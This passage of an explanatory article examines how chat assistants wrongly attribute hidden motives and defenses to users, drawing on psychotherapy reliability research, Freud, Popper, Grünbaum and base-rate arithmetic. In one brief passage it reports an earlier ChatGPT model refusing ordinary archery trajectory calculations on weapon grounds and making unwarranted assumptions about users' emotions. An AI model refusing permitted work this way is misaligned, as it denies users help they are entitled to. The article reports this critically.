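# Risks of language models attributing hidden motives and defenses to users

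## What it means to attribute a hidden motive or defense to a user

A language model attributes a hidden motive or defense to a user when it explains what the user wrote by a feeling, aim or mental process that the user did not mention. For example, when a user asks a chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for help with a difficult boss, the assistant may also tell her that she is afraid, wants approval or is avoiding something. If the user does not have that feeling, aim or process, the attribution is a misattribution.

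People attribute hidden motives and defenses to each other all the time, and therapists do it professionally. But a therapist can draw on hours of conversation and on the client's face, tone of voice and history, while an assistant often has only two typed sentences.

### One message and five replies

Suppose a user writes, "I've decided not to apply for the promotion. Help me write a short note to my manager." Here are five possible replies, each assuming more about the user than the one before.

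1. Do the task: the assistant writes the note.
2. Restate the decision: "You've decided not to apply, and you want to let your manager know."
3. Name a feeling: "This must be painful."
4. Name a motive: "You are afraid of failing."
5. Name a defense: "You are rationalizing."

If a user asks a model for a note declining a role and gives no reason, the model can write it from the request alone. A careful draft leaves out reasons too. Adding a line such as "I don't feel ready for the role" would attribute a motive to the user in a note the user will sign.

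A model can restate a user's decision using only what the user wrote. *Motivational Interviewing*, an article on a counseling style that draws out a client's own reasons for change, calls this a content reflection and describes it as generally less risky and less inferential than reflections of feeling or meaning.

"This must be painful" is different, because nothing in the message expresses pain, and people also turn down promotions with relief. *Empathic Conjectures in Emotionally Focused Couple Therapy (EFCT)* (Fatahian-Tehran, Chatha and Elliott, 2025) uses ten recorded sessions with one couple to work out what counts as an "empathic conjecture", a tentative guess at something the client feels but has not said. The therapist has to be guessing, and the guess has to have a "meaning match", which is something the client has just said or shown from which the therapist could plausibly have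 drawn it. In one example, the therapist tells the husband that he looks very sad, and the match is the sadness on his face. The promotion message contains nothing comparable. If the user had written "after three years of working toward it", the guess would have some basis.

To tell a user who turned down a job "You are afraid of failing", an assistant would need evidence about why she turned it down. Long hours, a dislike of managing people, a sick parent or a better offer elsewhere could each have led her to write the same message. Evidence for fear would have to be something these other explanations don't predict, such as her own admission or a record of backing away from things she says she wants. Even if she is afraid of failing, she may have turned the job down for another reason, such as the commute.

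The claim "You are rationalizing" needs the most support. A defense, or defense mechanism, is an often automatic way of keeping distress out of awareness or under control, such as denial, rationalization or humor. Di Giuseppe and Perry (2021), in *The Hierarchy of Defense Mechanisms*, define rationalization as devising "reassuring or self-serving but incorrect explanations" for one's own or others' behavior. The assistant would therefore need to know that the user gave an explanation, that it is false, that she had another motive, and that the false explanation protects her from distress. The promotion message doesn't meet the first condition because it contains no explanation. If the user had added "the hours are too long", the assistant would still need grounds for thinking that the hours were not the reason.

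### Reflection and interpretation

Psychotherapy researchers distinguish restating what a patient said from interpreting it. *A Systematic Review of the Association Between Interpretations and Immediate, Intermediate, and Distal Outcomes* (Zilcha-Mano, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) quotes a standard definition from the researcher Clara Hill, under which a therapist's remark is an interpretation when it goes beyond what the patient has "overtly stated or recognized" and supplies a new meaning, reason or explanation. Naming the fear and naming the rationalization are both interpretations under this definition. Naming the pain is also one if nothing in the message points to pain.

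A reflection, in the strict sense, restates what a person said and adds no new explanation. Counselors use the word more loosely. *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015), a guide to scoring counseling sessions, separates simple reflections from complex ones, which add substantial meaning or emphasis. In one example, a patient has had every kind of advice about blood sugar, doesn't follow it, doesn't know why, and wonders aloud about a death wish. The manual classes "You are pretty discouraged about this" as a simple reflection and "You don't know why you're sabotaging yourself" as a complex one. On the strict definition, the second remark is an interpretation, because it explains the patient's behavior as self-sabotage.

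In another example from the same manual, a client reports eating five fruits a day, but the chart shows two. The clinician points this out and adds that it can be easy to deceive yourself. Moyers and colleagues score that as a confrontation, even though the clinician has the chart.

Interpretations also differ in depth. *An Empirical Investigation of Defense Interpretation Depth, Defensive Functioning, and Alliance Strength*, which examined 36 patients in short-term therapy, measured depth by how much the therapist said about the motive behind a defense and its origins in the patient's past. By this measure, "You are rationalizing" is shallow, and "You are rationalizing because you are afraid of failing, as you were at school" is deeper. The deeper interpretation adds one claim about the person's motive and another about their past, and either could be false.

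Therapists often soften such remarks. Fatahian-Tehran and colleagues identified 123 clear conjectures, and the therapist delivered 109 of them tentatively, with phrases like "maybe" or "I guess". Zilcha-Mano and colleagues also report advice to offer an interpretation as a hypothesis for the patient to explore. This is good practice because it makes disagreement easier, but it doesn't supply any evidence. "Maybe you are afraid of failing" still names a motive, and the message still gives no reason to choose that motive over others.

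### The seven levels of defense

The Defense Mechanism Rating Scales (DMRS), the main clinical tool for classifying defenses, sort about thirty defenses into seven levels, from least to most adaptive. Most of the everyday examples below follow *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which applies the levels to messages from people seeking emotional support.

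| Level | Defenses it contains | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Action | Acting out, passive aggression, help-rejecting complaining | After criticism at work, a person goes home and starts a fight over something minor |
| 2. Major image-distorting | Splitting, projective identification | A new boss is a genius who will solve everything |
| 3. Disavowal | Denial, rationalization, projection, autistic fantasy | A person blames a missed promotion on the boss's bias and not on weak performance |
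| 4. Minor image-distorting | Devaluation, idealization, omnipotence | A colleague's success was just luck |
| 5. Neurotic | Repression, dissociation, reaction formation, displacement | A person with an alarming deadline tidies the desk |
| 6. Obsessional | Isolation of affect, intellectualization, undoing | A person recounts a car accident in technical detail and without emotion |
| 7. High-adaptive | Affiliation, altruism, anticipation, humor, self-assertion, self-observation, sublimation, suppression | A person overwhelmed by a project calls a colleague to talk it through |

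The top level is healthy, and Di Giuseppe and Perry note that it overlaps with what other schools of psychology call positive coping. Joking about an embarrassing moment, reflecting on one's own reactions and asking a friend for support are all defenses in the technical sense, and none of them needs correcting. Saying that someone is using a defense in the DMRS sense therefore doesn't imply that anything is wrong, although "you're being defensive" is a criticism in everyday speech. Defenses also aren't always hidden from the person using them. *Initial validation of the Turkish version of the defense mechanisms rating scales-self-report-30* cites research in which people were partly or fully aware of some of their defenses, especially the mature ones.

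In the disavowal example, the sentence about the boss is an accurate report if the boss is biased, but a defense if the boss is fair and the work was poor. Telling which is true requires knowing facts about the office that the wording can't reveal. The decision not to apply might likewise reflect disavowal, self-observation, or no defense at all. Di Giuseppe and Perry's descriptive items for self-observation include exploring one's own motives and limitations to reach a more fulfilling decision.

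Clinical raters apply the Defense Mechanism Rating Scales (DMRS) to verbatim transcripts of clinical interviews or therapy sessions, as *Defensive Functioning of Individuals Diagnosed With Gender Dysphoria* describes. The manual gives them examples of possible and certain uses of each defense, and a list of similar defenses to rule out. For example, raters may score sublimation, the channeling of an unacceptable impulse into something like sport or art, only if they can show a strong functional link between the feeling and the activity. *Overview of the PsyDefDetect Shared Task at BioNLP 2026* (2026), a report on a competition in labeling defenses automatically, points out that the scales' original purpose was to build up a picture of a patient over time, not to classify single utterances.

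For that reason, Na and colleagues added two labels when they moved to short messages. "No Defense" covers greetings, thanks and plain exchanges of information. "Needs More Information" covers cases such as a vague "maybe" in answer to a deep emotional question. Choosing "Needs More Information" is a form of abstention, which means declining to attribute a motive because there is too little evidence. The promotion message, on its own, fits one of these two labels better than any of the seven levels.

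### Which motive, and whose

A model may attribute two kinds of hidden motive to a user. Some are psychological, such as fear, avoidance, or a need for approval. Others involve an intent to do harm. OpenAI conceded in *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026), its March announcement of a new ChatGPT model, that the previous model could come across as "making unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions", which covers both kinds. In one of the announcement's examples, the older model was asked why someone can't find love in San Francisco, and it began by assuring the user that "you're not broken", though the user had not suggested this. In another, it was asked for help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery, and it declined to help with hitting a real target on the grounds that this could make a weapon more effective.

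If a model wrongly tells a user that she is afraid of failing, it gives her a mistaken account of herself. If it wrongly suspects her of planning harm, she loses the help she came for. A developer may reasonably accept many false alarms about harmful intent, because missing a real case can hurt other people. It is hard to see a comparable case for telling many people that they are afraid of failing in order to catch the few who are. A model can also refuse without accusing anyone, for example by following a rule that withholds certain calculations from everybody.

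A model may attribute motives to the user or, as often happens, to somebody the user asks about. Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, gave three models prompts such as one about a supervisor who had been unusually cold in two meetings for no stated reason. They call it interpretive closure when a reply turns a situation that supports several readings into one settled account. A user can dispute a reading of herself, which the absent supervisor cannot do, but she may also take it more to heart.

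In practice, explanations of an event and claims about the person describing it get mixed together. One prompt in that study concerned a student who suspected that a teacher did not think much of them. Claude replied that the student was "probably reading too much into it", which answered a question about the teacher with a claim about the student. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separately scores how negative or positive an explanation of an event is and what it implies about the person telling the story.

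### Terms for judging an attribution

Inter-rater agreement is how often independent raters give the same label to the same material. Researchers usually correct it for agreement expected by chance, using statistics such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. On both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

A rating is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and agreement between raters does not show that it does. Two raters who learned from the same handbook may both wrongly label the promotion message a rationalization.

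The base rate of a motive or defense is the share of people, or of messages, in which it is present. If few of the people who decline promotions do so out of fear, even a perceptive reader can be wrong in most of the cases where they attribute fear. The share of attributions that are correct is called the positive predictive value.

Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated assistant is almost always right when it calls something "almost certain" and right much less often when it says "possibly." When Fong and colleagues had a simulated user return to the same ambiguous event over four turns, the models expressed more certainty in their final answers than in their first. The user had added no evidence about the event, so something other than the facts of the case raised the models' stated confidence.

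### Why models produce such readings

Language models can learn to attribute hidden motives without being programmed to, because much of the text they are trained on explains why people do things. This text includes novels, biographies, advice columns, self-help books, case histories and forum threads about relationships. In such writing, a character who turns down a promotion usually has a secret reason that comes out later, since a simple refusal makes a weak story. It is hard to say how much of the habit comes from this source, but a model that continues text in familiar ways has many examples of therapy language and character analysis to draw on.

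Developers and users also ask models to be perceptive. Yuan and colleagues cite research on how developers optimize models for answers that appear helpful, coherent and in line with what users expect. A false account of someone's hidden motive can have all of these qualities. OpenAI praised its new model for "recognizing the subtext of questions" in the same announcement in which it regretted unwarranted assumptions about emotions. The company wants its model to find unwritten meaning without inventing any, which is difficult when the user has written only two sentences.

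Counseling has a similar ideal. Under the scoring manual by Moyers and colleagues, a clinician earns four out of five for empathy if their understanding is accurate but mostly limited to what the client has said outright. The fifth point is for grasping what the client "means but has not yet said". However, coders normally base the score on a twenty-minute stretch of conversation, in which the client could correct the clinician's mistakes.

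## Why such a claim is hard to check, and what base rates do to it

Asking a user whether she is afraid of failing can't settle the question alone, because a person may not know about a hidden motive or may not want to admit it. Psychoanalysts faced this problem long before chat assistants existed, and the most careful arguments about it concern psychoanalysis.

### What a patient's yes or no is worth

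In *Constructions in Analysis*, Sigmund Freud (1937) answered a critic who had accused analysts of playing "Heads I win, tails you lose". The critic complained that analysts count themselves right whether or not the patient agrees with an interpretation, because they call any disagreement resistance, meaning opposition to a painful truth.

Freud thought this unfair. He was writing about "constructions", which are accounts of a forgotten piece of the patient's early life, such as jealousy at the birth of a sibling. He argued that a plain yes is ambiguous, because the patient may recognize the truth or may agree because agreeing helps keep some other truth hidden. He gave weight to a yes only if the patient then produced new memories that completed and extended the construction.

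Freud gave a patient's no even less weight than a yes. He thought it was occasionally legitimate dissent but far more often resistance, and that the only safe conclusion was that the construction was incomplete. He conceded that a no is "no evidence of the correctness of a construction", so his view gives a good deal of support to ignoring denials but none to treating them as proof.

Freud trusted indirect signs. One was the remark "I've never thought of that", which he translated without hesitation as a yes. Another was a slip of the tongue. Freud had suggested to a patient that "Jauner", a name in the patient's dreams, stood for "Gauner", the German for swindler. The patient objected that this was too far-fetched ("gewagt"), but pronounced the word "jewagt", and Freud counted the slip as confirmation.

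These signs are weaker than Freud believed. Someone who has never had a feeling will also say that she never thought of it, and a patient who has just been discussing "Jauner" and "Gauner" might mix up a j and a g for that reason alone. To use either sign as evidence, Freud needed to know how often it follows a wrong construction, and he offered no figures.

As a last resort, he relied on time, writing that a construction was a conjecture and that only the further course of the analysis could show whether it was correct. An analyst who sees a patient for months can at least wait, but an assistant that tells a user what they fear while drafting a note to a manager may get only one more message from them, or none.

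### Theories that fit every answer

In a Cambridge lecture published as *Science* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper doubted that more clinical observation would help. He recalled describing a child's case in 1919 to Alfred Adler, whose school of psychology explained behavior by feelings of inferiority. Adler analyzed the case easily, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that it had presumably now become thousand-and-one-fold. Popper suspected that the earlier cases were no sounder, because Adler had interpreted each one using his theory and then counted it as support for the theory.

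Popper illustrated the problem with one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian can say that the first man suffers from repression and that the second has achieved sublimation. An Adlerian can say that both men feel inferior, and that the first needs to prove he dares to commit a crime and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. Popper could not think of any behavior that either theory would fail to explain.

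He contrasted this with Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity bends starlight. If photographs taken during the 1919 eclipse had shown no bending, that would have been strong evidence against the theory. For Popper, a confirmation counts only if it comes from a risky prediction like this. He added in a footnote that analysts would have to agree beforehand on which observations would refute their theory.

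A reader can easily treat "You are afraid of failing" the way Adler treated his case. If the user passes up the promotion, she is avoiding failure, and if she applies for it, she is proving to herself that she isn't afraid. If she thanks the assistant, the remark was perceptive, and if she is annoyed, she is annoyed because it was true. A reader who would count all of these as support can't learn from any of them whether the claim is true.

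The sentence "You are afraid of failing" can be tested, however. Von Eckardt (1983), in *Adolf Grünbaum*, a survey of the work of Popper's main opponent on this subject, describes two charges that philosophers have brought against psychoanalysis. One is that the theory is too vague to have definite consequences. The other is that its supporters explain away contrary evidence. The sentence about fear is mostly open to the second charge. If the user declined the job out of fear, she should be more willing to take it for a trial period with a guaranteed way back. If she declined because of the hours, the trial period should make much less difference. An assistant that made this prediction before hearing her answer would be taking a risk in Popper's sense.

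### Grünbaum and the tally argument

In *Popper's fundamental misdiagnosis of the scientific defects of freudian psychoanalysis* (2009), the philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum objected that Popper had concluded that nothing could contradict Freud because Popper himself could not imagine a contrary case. Such cases are easy to find. For example, Freud held that people have a universal tendency to forget what is disagreeable. In *A century of psychoanalysis*, Grünbaum replied that some people cannot get rid of distressing memories, as Freud himself had admitted.

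Grünbaum also mentioned, in a letter to The New York Review of Books, a test he had proposed for Freud's theory that repressed homosexual desire causes paranoia. If the theory is true, paranoia should become rarer as a society grows more tolerant and fewer people repress such desires. Researchers can check this without relying on evidence from psychoanalytic sessions.

In *Précis of The Foundations of Psychoanalysis*, Grünbaum (1986) objected to the evidence, arguing that what patients say and do in analysis tends to be a product of the analyst's self-fulfilling expectations. In The New York Review of Books, he cited the analyst Judd Marmor, who had noticed that patients of Freudian analysts bring up Oedipal material while patients of Jungian analysts bring up archetypes, so each school finds its theory confirmed.

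Freud saw this danger. Von Eckardt quotes a lecture of 1917 in which he imagines his audience objecting that an analyst may force on the patient whatever the analyst wants to find. He replied that a doctor can easily win a patient over to a false theory, but that this affects only the patient's intelligence and leaves the illness alone. The patient's conflicts will be resolved only if the ideas supplied by the doctor "tally with what is real in him". Grünbaum named this the tally argument. Set out in steps, it runs:

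1. Only psychoanalysis can give a patient correct insight into the unconscious causes of a neurosis.
2. A patient can overcome the neurosis only with that insight.
3. This patient's analysis succeeded, and the neurosis is gone.
4. Therefore the analyst's interpretations of the hidden causes were correct.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and Grünbaum admired the strategy. If it worked, every cure would show that the interpretations leading to it were correct, which would answer the objection about suggestion. But it fails at the second step. Some people recover from neuroses without treatment, as Freud conceded, and others recover after therapies that involve no psychoanalytic insight. The objection about suggestion therefore stands, because a patient in analysis might have recovered anyway, or because patient and doctor expected the treatment to work, even if the interpretations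 were wrong.

Not everyone accepts this reading of Freud. *The "Tally Argument" and the Validation of Psychoanalysis* disputes that Freud had to claim that only psychoanalysis can cure, and Derksen, in *Does the Tally Argument Make Freud a Sophisticated Methodologist?*, denies that the argument was Freud's main defense. Both may be right about Freud. But if correct insight makes recovery more likely without being necessary for it, then recovery is only modest evidence that the insight was correct.

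Developers of assistants can easily make a similar inference by taking positive feedback as a sign that a comment about a user's motives was true. A user may say that a comment about her fear of failure really helped, or rate the answer highly, even if the comment was false. She may feel better because something seemed to pay attention to her, or because a neat explanation is a relief after weeks of indecision.

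Grünbaum argued in *The Role of the Case Study Method in the Foundations of Psychoanalysis* that free association, in which the patient reports whatever comes to mind, cannot establish causes even when the analyst has not influenced what the patient says. Suppose the user starts writing freely about the promotion and arrives at an exam she failed at sixteen. This shows that she connects the two, but not that the exam made her turn down the job.

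### People can be wrong about their own reasons

People can be mistaken about why they do things, so an assistant can't reliably check an interpretation by letting the user decide whether it is right. That rule would be simple and respectful, and it is roughly the view the philosopher Jürgen Habermas took of psychoanalysis. According to Von Eckardt, he held that an interpretation is valid only to the extent that the person it describes recognizes herself in it.

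The classic evidence comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey in a store, they asked 52 passersby to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually all of them said no when the researchers asked directly whether it could have affected their choice.

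Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgments. When asked why they did something, they draw on shared ideas about what usually causes such behavior, and they are right when those ideas happen to fit. Grünbaum used these findings to dispute the suggestion that successfully analyzed patients could vouch for their analysts' interpretations. The findings are also evidence against Habermas's rule. If virtually all the shoppers could sincerely deny an influence that clearly affected the group as a whole, a user's sincere denial doesn't prove that she is unafraid.

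Later critics thought the conclusion too sweeping. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson's claim, as stated, was hard to refute. They also thought it unfair to expect participants to notice an effect that shows up only when researchers compare groups of people, since each shopper sees one table once. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can report accurately on what they are attending to, especially if they speak while doing a task, and that many of the failures came from asking for explanations afterward. It is also possible that position influenced a shopper's impression of the knit, and that she reported that impression correctly when she praised the right-hand pair.

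The experiment also gives no reason to think an outside reader would do better. Nisbett and Wilson detected the position effect by arranging the stockings and counting choices, and could not have detected it by listening closely to one shopper. In other studies they found that observers who only read a description of a situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it, including the same mistakes. A language model has learned those shared explanations from text and has no obvious advantage over these observers. The user also knows things the model doesn't, such as whether she has another offer or a sick parent. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their own plans, feelings and history far better than observers do.

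So a denial is evidence, but not conclusive. How much it should count depends on how likely the claim was beforehand and on who tends to deny such claims.

### How a good reader can be wrong most of the time

The following numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for fear of failure among people who turn down promotions.

Suppose 1,000 users each ask for help with a note declining a promotion, and 50 of them (5%) are declining because they are afraid of failing. An assistant attributes this fear to 80% of the users who have it (its sensitivity) and makes no such attribution for 90% of those who don't (its specificity).

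Of the 50 users who are afraid of failing, the assistant correctly identifies 40. Of the 950 who are not, it wrongly attributes the fear to 95. It therefore tells 135 users that they are afraid of failing and is right about 40 of them, a positive predictive value of about 30%.

The errors come mainly from the size of the unafraid group. If the assistant wrongly attributes fear to 10% of 950 unafraid people, it makes 95 false attributions, more than the 40 correct ones it makes by identifying 80% of 50 afraid people. The table keeps these two rates fixed and changes only the base rate.

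| Share of users who have the motive | Correct attributions per 1,000 users | False attributions per 1,000 users | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |

At the 5% base rate, an assistant that never attributed fear to anyone would be right about 950 users, compared with 895 for the perceptive assistant. The perceptive assistant would have to raise its specificity from 90% to almost 96% for even half of its attributions to be correct, and to about 99.5% for nine in ten to be correct.

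An assistant may sometimes be right to mention a possible motive, and how likely the motive should be before it does so depends on how harmful each kind of error is. But if a remark is true of three in ten of the people who hear it, the assistant should not state it as fact, as in "You are afraid of failing."

A low base rate is also easy to overlook during a conversation. The assistant sees one user, who has just written something that fits the fear, and not the hundreds of others who wrote the same thing for different reasons. Adler was in a similar position, despite his thousandfold experience. Unless someone had checked those thousand cases by other means, he could not learn from them how often he had been wrong.

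### What a denial does to the odds

Suppose the assistant tells all 135 of these users that they are afraid of failing. Some will deny it because they are not afraid, and others because they are embarrassed or haven't noticed the fear. Assume that 80% of the users who are afraid deny it, as do 95% of those who are not. These figures are also illustrative, and the 80% already allows generously for hidden motives.

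Of the 40 users who are afraid, 32 deny it, as do about 90 of the 95 who are not. So 32 of the roughly 122 users who deny being afraid are afraid, or about 26%. The denial has lowered the probability from 30% to 26%. Freud was right that a no can be weak evidence, but here it is evidence against the interpretation.

It could point the other way only under one condition. Call the probability before the denial p, the share of people with the motive who deny it d₁, and the share of people without the motive who deny it d₀. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a denial is

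p × d₁ / (p × d₁ + (1 − p) × d₀)

The denominator is the overall share of people who deny the motive, an average of d₁ and d₀ weighted by how common each group is. If p is strictly between 0 and 1, the result exceeds p exactly when d₁ exceeds this average, which happens exactly when d₁ exceeds d₀. A denial therefore supports the attribution only if people who have the motive deny it more often than people who lack it. If both groups deny it equally often, the denial leaves the probability at p, which is close to what Freud claimed about a patient's "no".

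One could argue that the condition holds for certain motives, because the people who have them have something to hide. If we swap the two figures, so that 95% of those who are afraid deny it and only 80% of the others do, a denial raises the probability from 30% to 33%. But only 2 of the 40 frightened users then accept the interpretation, compared with 19 of the other 95, so among users who accept it the probability drops to under 10%. If denial makes an interpretation more likely, acceptance must make it less likely, so the policy that Freud's critic described, in which both answers confirm the analyst, is arithmetically impossible.

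How vehemently a user denies a claim is separate evidence from the denial itself. To weigh it, an assistant would need to know how often people protest strongly when such a claim is true and how often they do so when it is false. People also protest strongly when someone says something false and personal about them, so without those two rates an assistant can't treat an angry reply as a confession.

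A user's agreement needs the same scrutiny. With the original figures, 8 of the frightened users and about 5 of the others accept the reading, so agreement raises the probability that a user is frightened from 30% to about 63%. This large increase depends on people seldom accepting a false reading. If an assistant's confident tone led 20% of the users who are not frightened to accept it, the same proportion as among those who are, agreement would leave the probability at 30%. This calculation illustrates Grünbaum's worry about suggestion, and experiments in which researchers give people false accounts of themselves show how realistic that worry is.

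### What a typed message leaves out

In the worked example, the assistant names the fear for 80% of users who have it and 10% of users who don't. It could be this accurate from a message alone only if the two groups tended to word their messages differently. The promotion message could come from either group. If both are equally likely to write it, the probability that the writer has the fear stays at the base rate of 5%, however intelligent the reader is.

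Freud compared the analyst to an archaeologist reconstructing a building from its remains, but thought the analyst had an advantage because the patient is alive and keeps supplying new material. This material includes dreams, associations, and old emotional reactions repeated toward the analyst. A typed request contains none of it. It also lacks the pause before an answer and the tone of voice, which might distinguish relief from regret. These cues can mislead a therapist too, but a reader of text doesn't have them and may imagine a tone the user never had.

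The user's history matters more. If she has turned down four promotions, each after weeks of saying how much she wanted it, the hours or the commute become less likely explanations. What she does next would also help. If the company cuts the hours and she applies, the hours look like the real reason. If she finds a new objection instead, fear becomes more plausible, although she may have had two objections all along. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations has only the parts of this history that the user chose to type.

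Users also leave things out because the task doesn't require them. Someone who wants a short note about her decision has no reason to explain the decision to the model drafting it. A therapist might find it telling if a patient described a major decision without giving a reason, but the omission is normal in a request for a note. Interpreting it as concealment wrongly attributes to the person something that comes from the kind of request she made.

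Even a real clue in the text may not settle the question. Suppose the user adds, "I always talk myself out of these things", and people who decline out of fear are five times as likely to write this as people who decline for other reasons. The probability of fear then rises from 5% to about 21%. A second clue of the same strength would raise it to about 57%, but only if it were independent of the first. Two sentences typed in the same low mood on the same evening are rarely independent, and a reader who treats them as if they were will be overconfident.

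## How far trained clinicians agree about defenses and motives

Researchers can test whether trained clinicians who study the same material attribute the same hidden motive to a person, even when nobody can establish what the motive is. If the clinicians usually disagree, a confident reading by any one of them deserves little trust.

### Six analysts and the same notes

In the fall of 1956, six analysts at the Chicago Institute for Psychoanalysis began studying why colleagues with the same training so often interpret the same patient differently. They gave up after three years. Philip Seitz, who coordinated the project, described it in a chapter of *Methods of Research in Psychotherapy* (Gottschalk and Auerbach, 1966) and conceded that he was, in a sense, reporting a failure.

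Each week the analysts received notes a treating analyst had written during and after sessions. Some notes covered a small piece of material, such as a patient's first dream in treatment, and others came from a single case the group followed over time. Each analyst independently wrote down what had set off the patient's current conflict, which motive was disturbing the patient, what opposing motive (often a fear) it had aroused, and how the patient was defending against the conflict. They also listed the evidence for and against their reading. A secretary circulated the write-ups without names, each analyst wrote a second version, and the group met to debate them.

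Two readings counted as agreeing only if the whole group accepted that they agreed. By this strict standard, the analysts reached satisfactory consensus in very few attempts. They agreed most often about the disturbing motive and least often about the defenses.

Five analysts who interpreted the same filmed interview disagreed about the patient's motives. The patient had expected his own analyst, Al, to be present while a woman consultant interviewed him, but Al left unexpectedly. All five traced the patient's conflict to the consultation and Al's departure. Three thought he was struggling with hostile, competitive impulses toward Al, a fourth thought he wanted to please the interviewer, and the fifth thought he had passive homosexual feelings toward Al. The defenses they listed included identification with the aggressor, projection, and denial of his own successes. The group then spent eight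 two-hour meetings on these interpretations and, if anything, discovered more disagreements.

Seitz's own reading of the interview relied heavily on a few words. The patient had complained about a colleague who made "cutting comments" and was trying to "undercut" Al. Seitz inferred that the patient was really describing himself and unconsciously wished to castrate his analyst. Seitz also listed passages that his reading did not explain well, such as the patient's insistence that the colleague needed more analysis.

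Seitz thought the analysts' main fault was trusting their intuition too much. Some had judged a hunch by how forcefully it struck them. The group moved toward having an analyst first imagine an interpretation, then return to the interview to see how much of it the interpretation explained. Seitz considered it progress when analysts began to notice facts that did not fit their own ideas. He also argued that one act can serve several motives, so analysts who disagreed might each be partly right. That may be true, but an analyst who presents one of several motives as the explanation still misleads the patient.

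The group usually found it harder to agree about a small piece of material, such as one dream, than about a whole interview. This suggests that agreement about a two-sentence message would also be hard to reach. More material may help only modestly, because Seitz attributed the better agreement to formulations becoming more abstract as the material got longer, which made them easier to reconcile.

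The project had limits. The analysts all came from one institute, and they usually worked from notes in which the treating analyst had already chosen what to record. Much of the material came from early in treatment, which Seitz believed is when conflicts are hardest to see. More recently, very experienced clinicians with a similar theoretical outlook have produced reliable formulations without elaborate instructions. But a shared outlook can also lead clinicians to make the same mistake, as Marmor's remark about Freudian and Jungian analysts suggests.

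### Asking narrower questions

Later researchers got better agreement by giving raters less freedom. The best-known method is the Core Conflictual Relationship Theme (CCRT), which Lester Luborsky introduced in 1977. It assumes that people repeat a central pattern across their relationships, including the one with their therapist. Researchers transcribe therapy sessions or interviews about incidents with other people. One set of judges marks where each story begins and ends. Other judges then decide what the person wanted in each story, how the other people responded, and how the person then reacted. The most frequent wish and the most frequent responses make up the theme. For example, a patient may repeatedly tell stories in which they want support, others turn away, and they withdraw.

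*Core conflictual relationship theme*, a paper on a simplified scoring method, collects kappas from earlier studies. The last row of the table gives the results for six pairs of raters who used the simplified version.

| Material | Wish | Response from others | Response of self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy sessions of 35 adult patients | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Sessions, dreams and interviews, average of six studies | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
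| Interviews with 6 volunteers who were not patients | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Simplified scoring, 15 to 27 ratings per pair | 0.26–0.52 | 0.29–0.60 | 0.31–0.58 |

Two raters produced the figures for the 35 patients. Those figures and the averages below them are weighted kappas, which count near misses as partial agreement. The study of six volunteers used ordinary kappa, which counts near misses as disagreement, and this may partly explain its lower figures.

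Practice seems to improve agreement. In another study in the same collection, 16 people scored stories from two patients. Agreement was 0.70 among the experienced scorers and 0.58 among the 11 inexperienced ones. But with only two patients, the difference may be due as much to those patients' stories as to the scorers' experience.

Ordinary kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If two raters would pick the same wish a fifth of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.30 means that they pick the same wish in 44% of cases. Under the simplified scoring, four of the six pairs had a kappa of 0.30 or lower for wishes. Agreement about the wish is also lowest, or tied for lowest, in each of the three earlier sets of results. A patient telling a story usually reports what other people did, but judges often have to infer what the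 patient wanted from those people.

Plan formulation, another structured method, narrows the task differently. Clinicians read transcripts of early sessions and list the patient's likely goals, the beliefs that stand in the way, and insights that might help. Researchers combine the lists, and judges rate how well each item fits the patient. To agree, the judges only have to give similar ratings to motives that others have already listed, whereas Seitz's analysts had to come up with the same motive independently.

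Researchers can raise reliability further by averaging several judges. If the ratings of any two judges correlate at 0.5, the average of five judges has a reliability of about 0.83, by a standard formula in which r is the correlation between single judges and k is their number:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is a sensible way to do research, but a patient normally hears from one clinician, whose reliability in this example is still 0.5.

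### Levels of defense and named defenses

Trained raters using the Defense Mechanism Rating Scales (DMRS) agree well about a patient's overall defensive functioning but only moderately about individual defenses such as denial or projection. *Preliminary Reliability and Validity of the DMRS-SR-30*, a study of a questionnaire version of the scales, cites intraclass correlations above 0.80 for overall functioning and for the seven defense levels, and between 0.50 and 0.60 for individual defenses. An intraclass correlation close to 1 means that nearly all the variation in scores comes from differences between patients rather than between raters.

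Raters agree more about levels than about individual defenses, partly because levels are coarser. Suppose a patient says, "The layoffs won't affect me. My department always does fine." One rater may hear denial and another rationalization. They disagree about the defense but agree about the level, since both defenses belong to the disavowal level. Researchers often merge the levels further, into mature, neurotic and immature defenses. A rater who hears denial then also agrees with one who hears devaluation, because both defenses are classed as immature.

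The other reason is that each score summarizes a whole transcript. *Defensive Functioning of Individuals Diagnosed With Gender Dysphoria* defines a patient's score for a level as the proportion of defenses in the transcript that belong to that level. Overall defensive functioning is a weighted average from 1 to 7. If two raters each find 20 defenses in an interview and each assign five to the disavowal level, both give the patient a disavowal score of 25%, even if they chose five different sentences. High agreement about such scores therefore doesn't show how often two raters would give the same sentence the same label.

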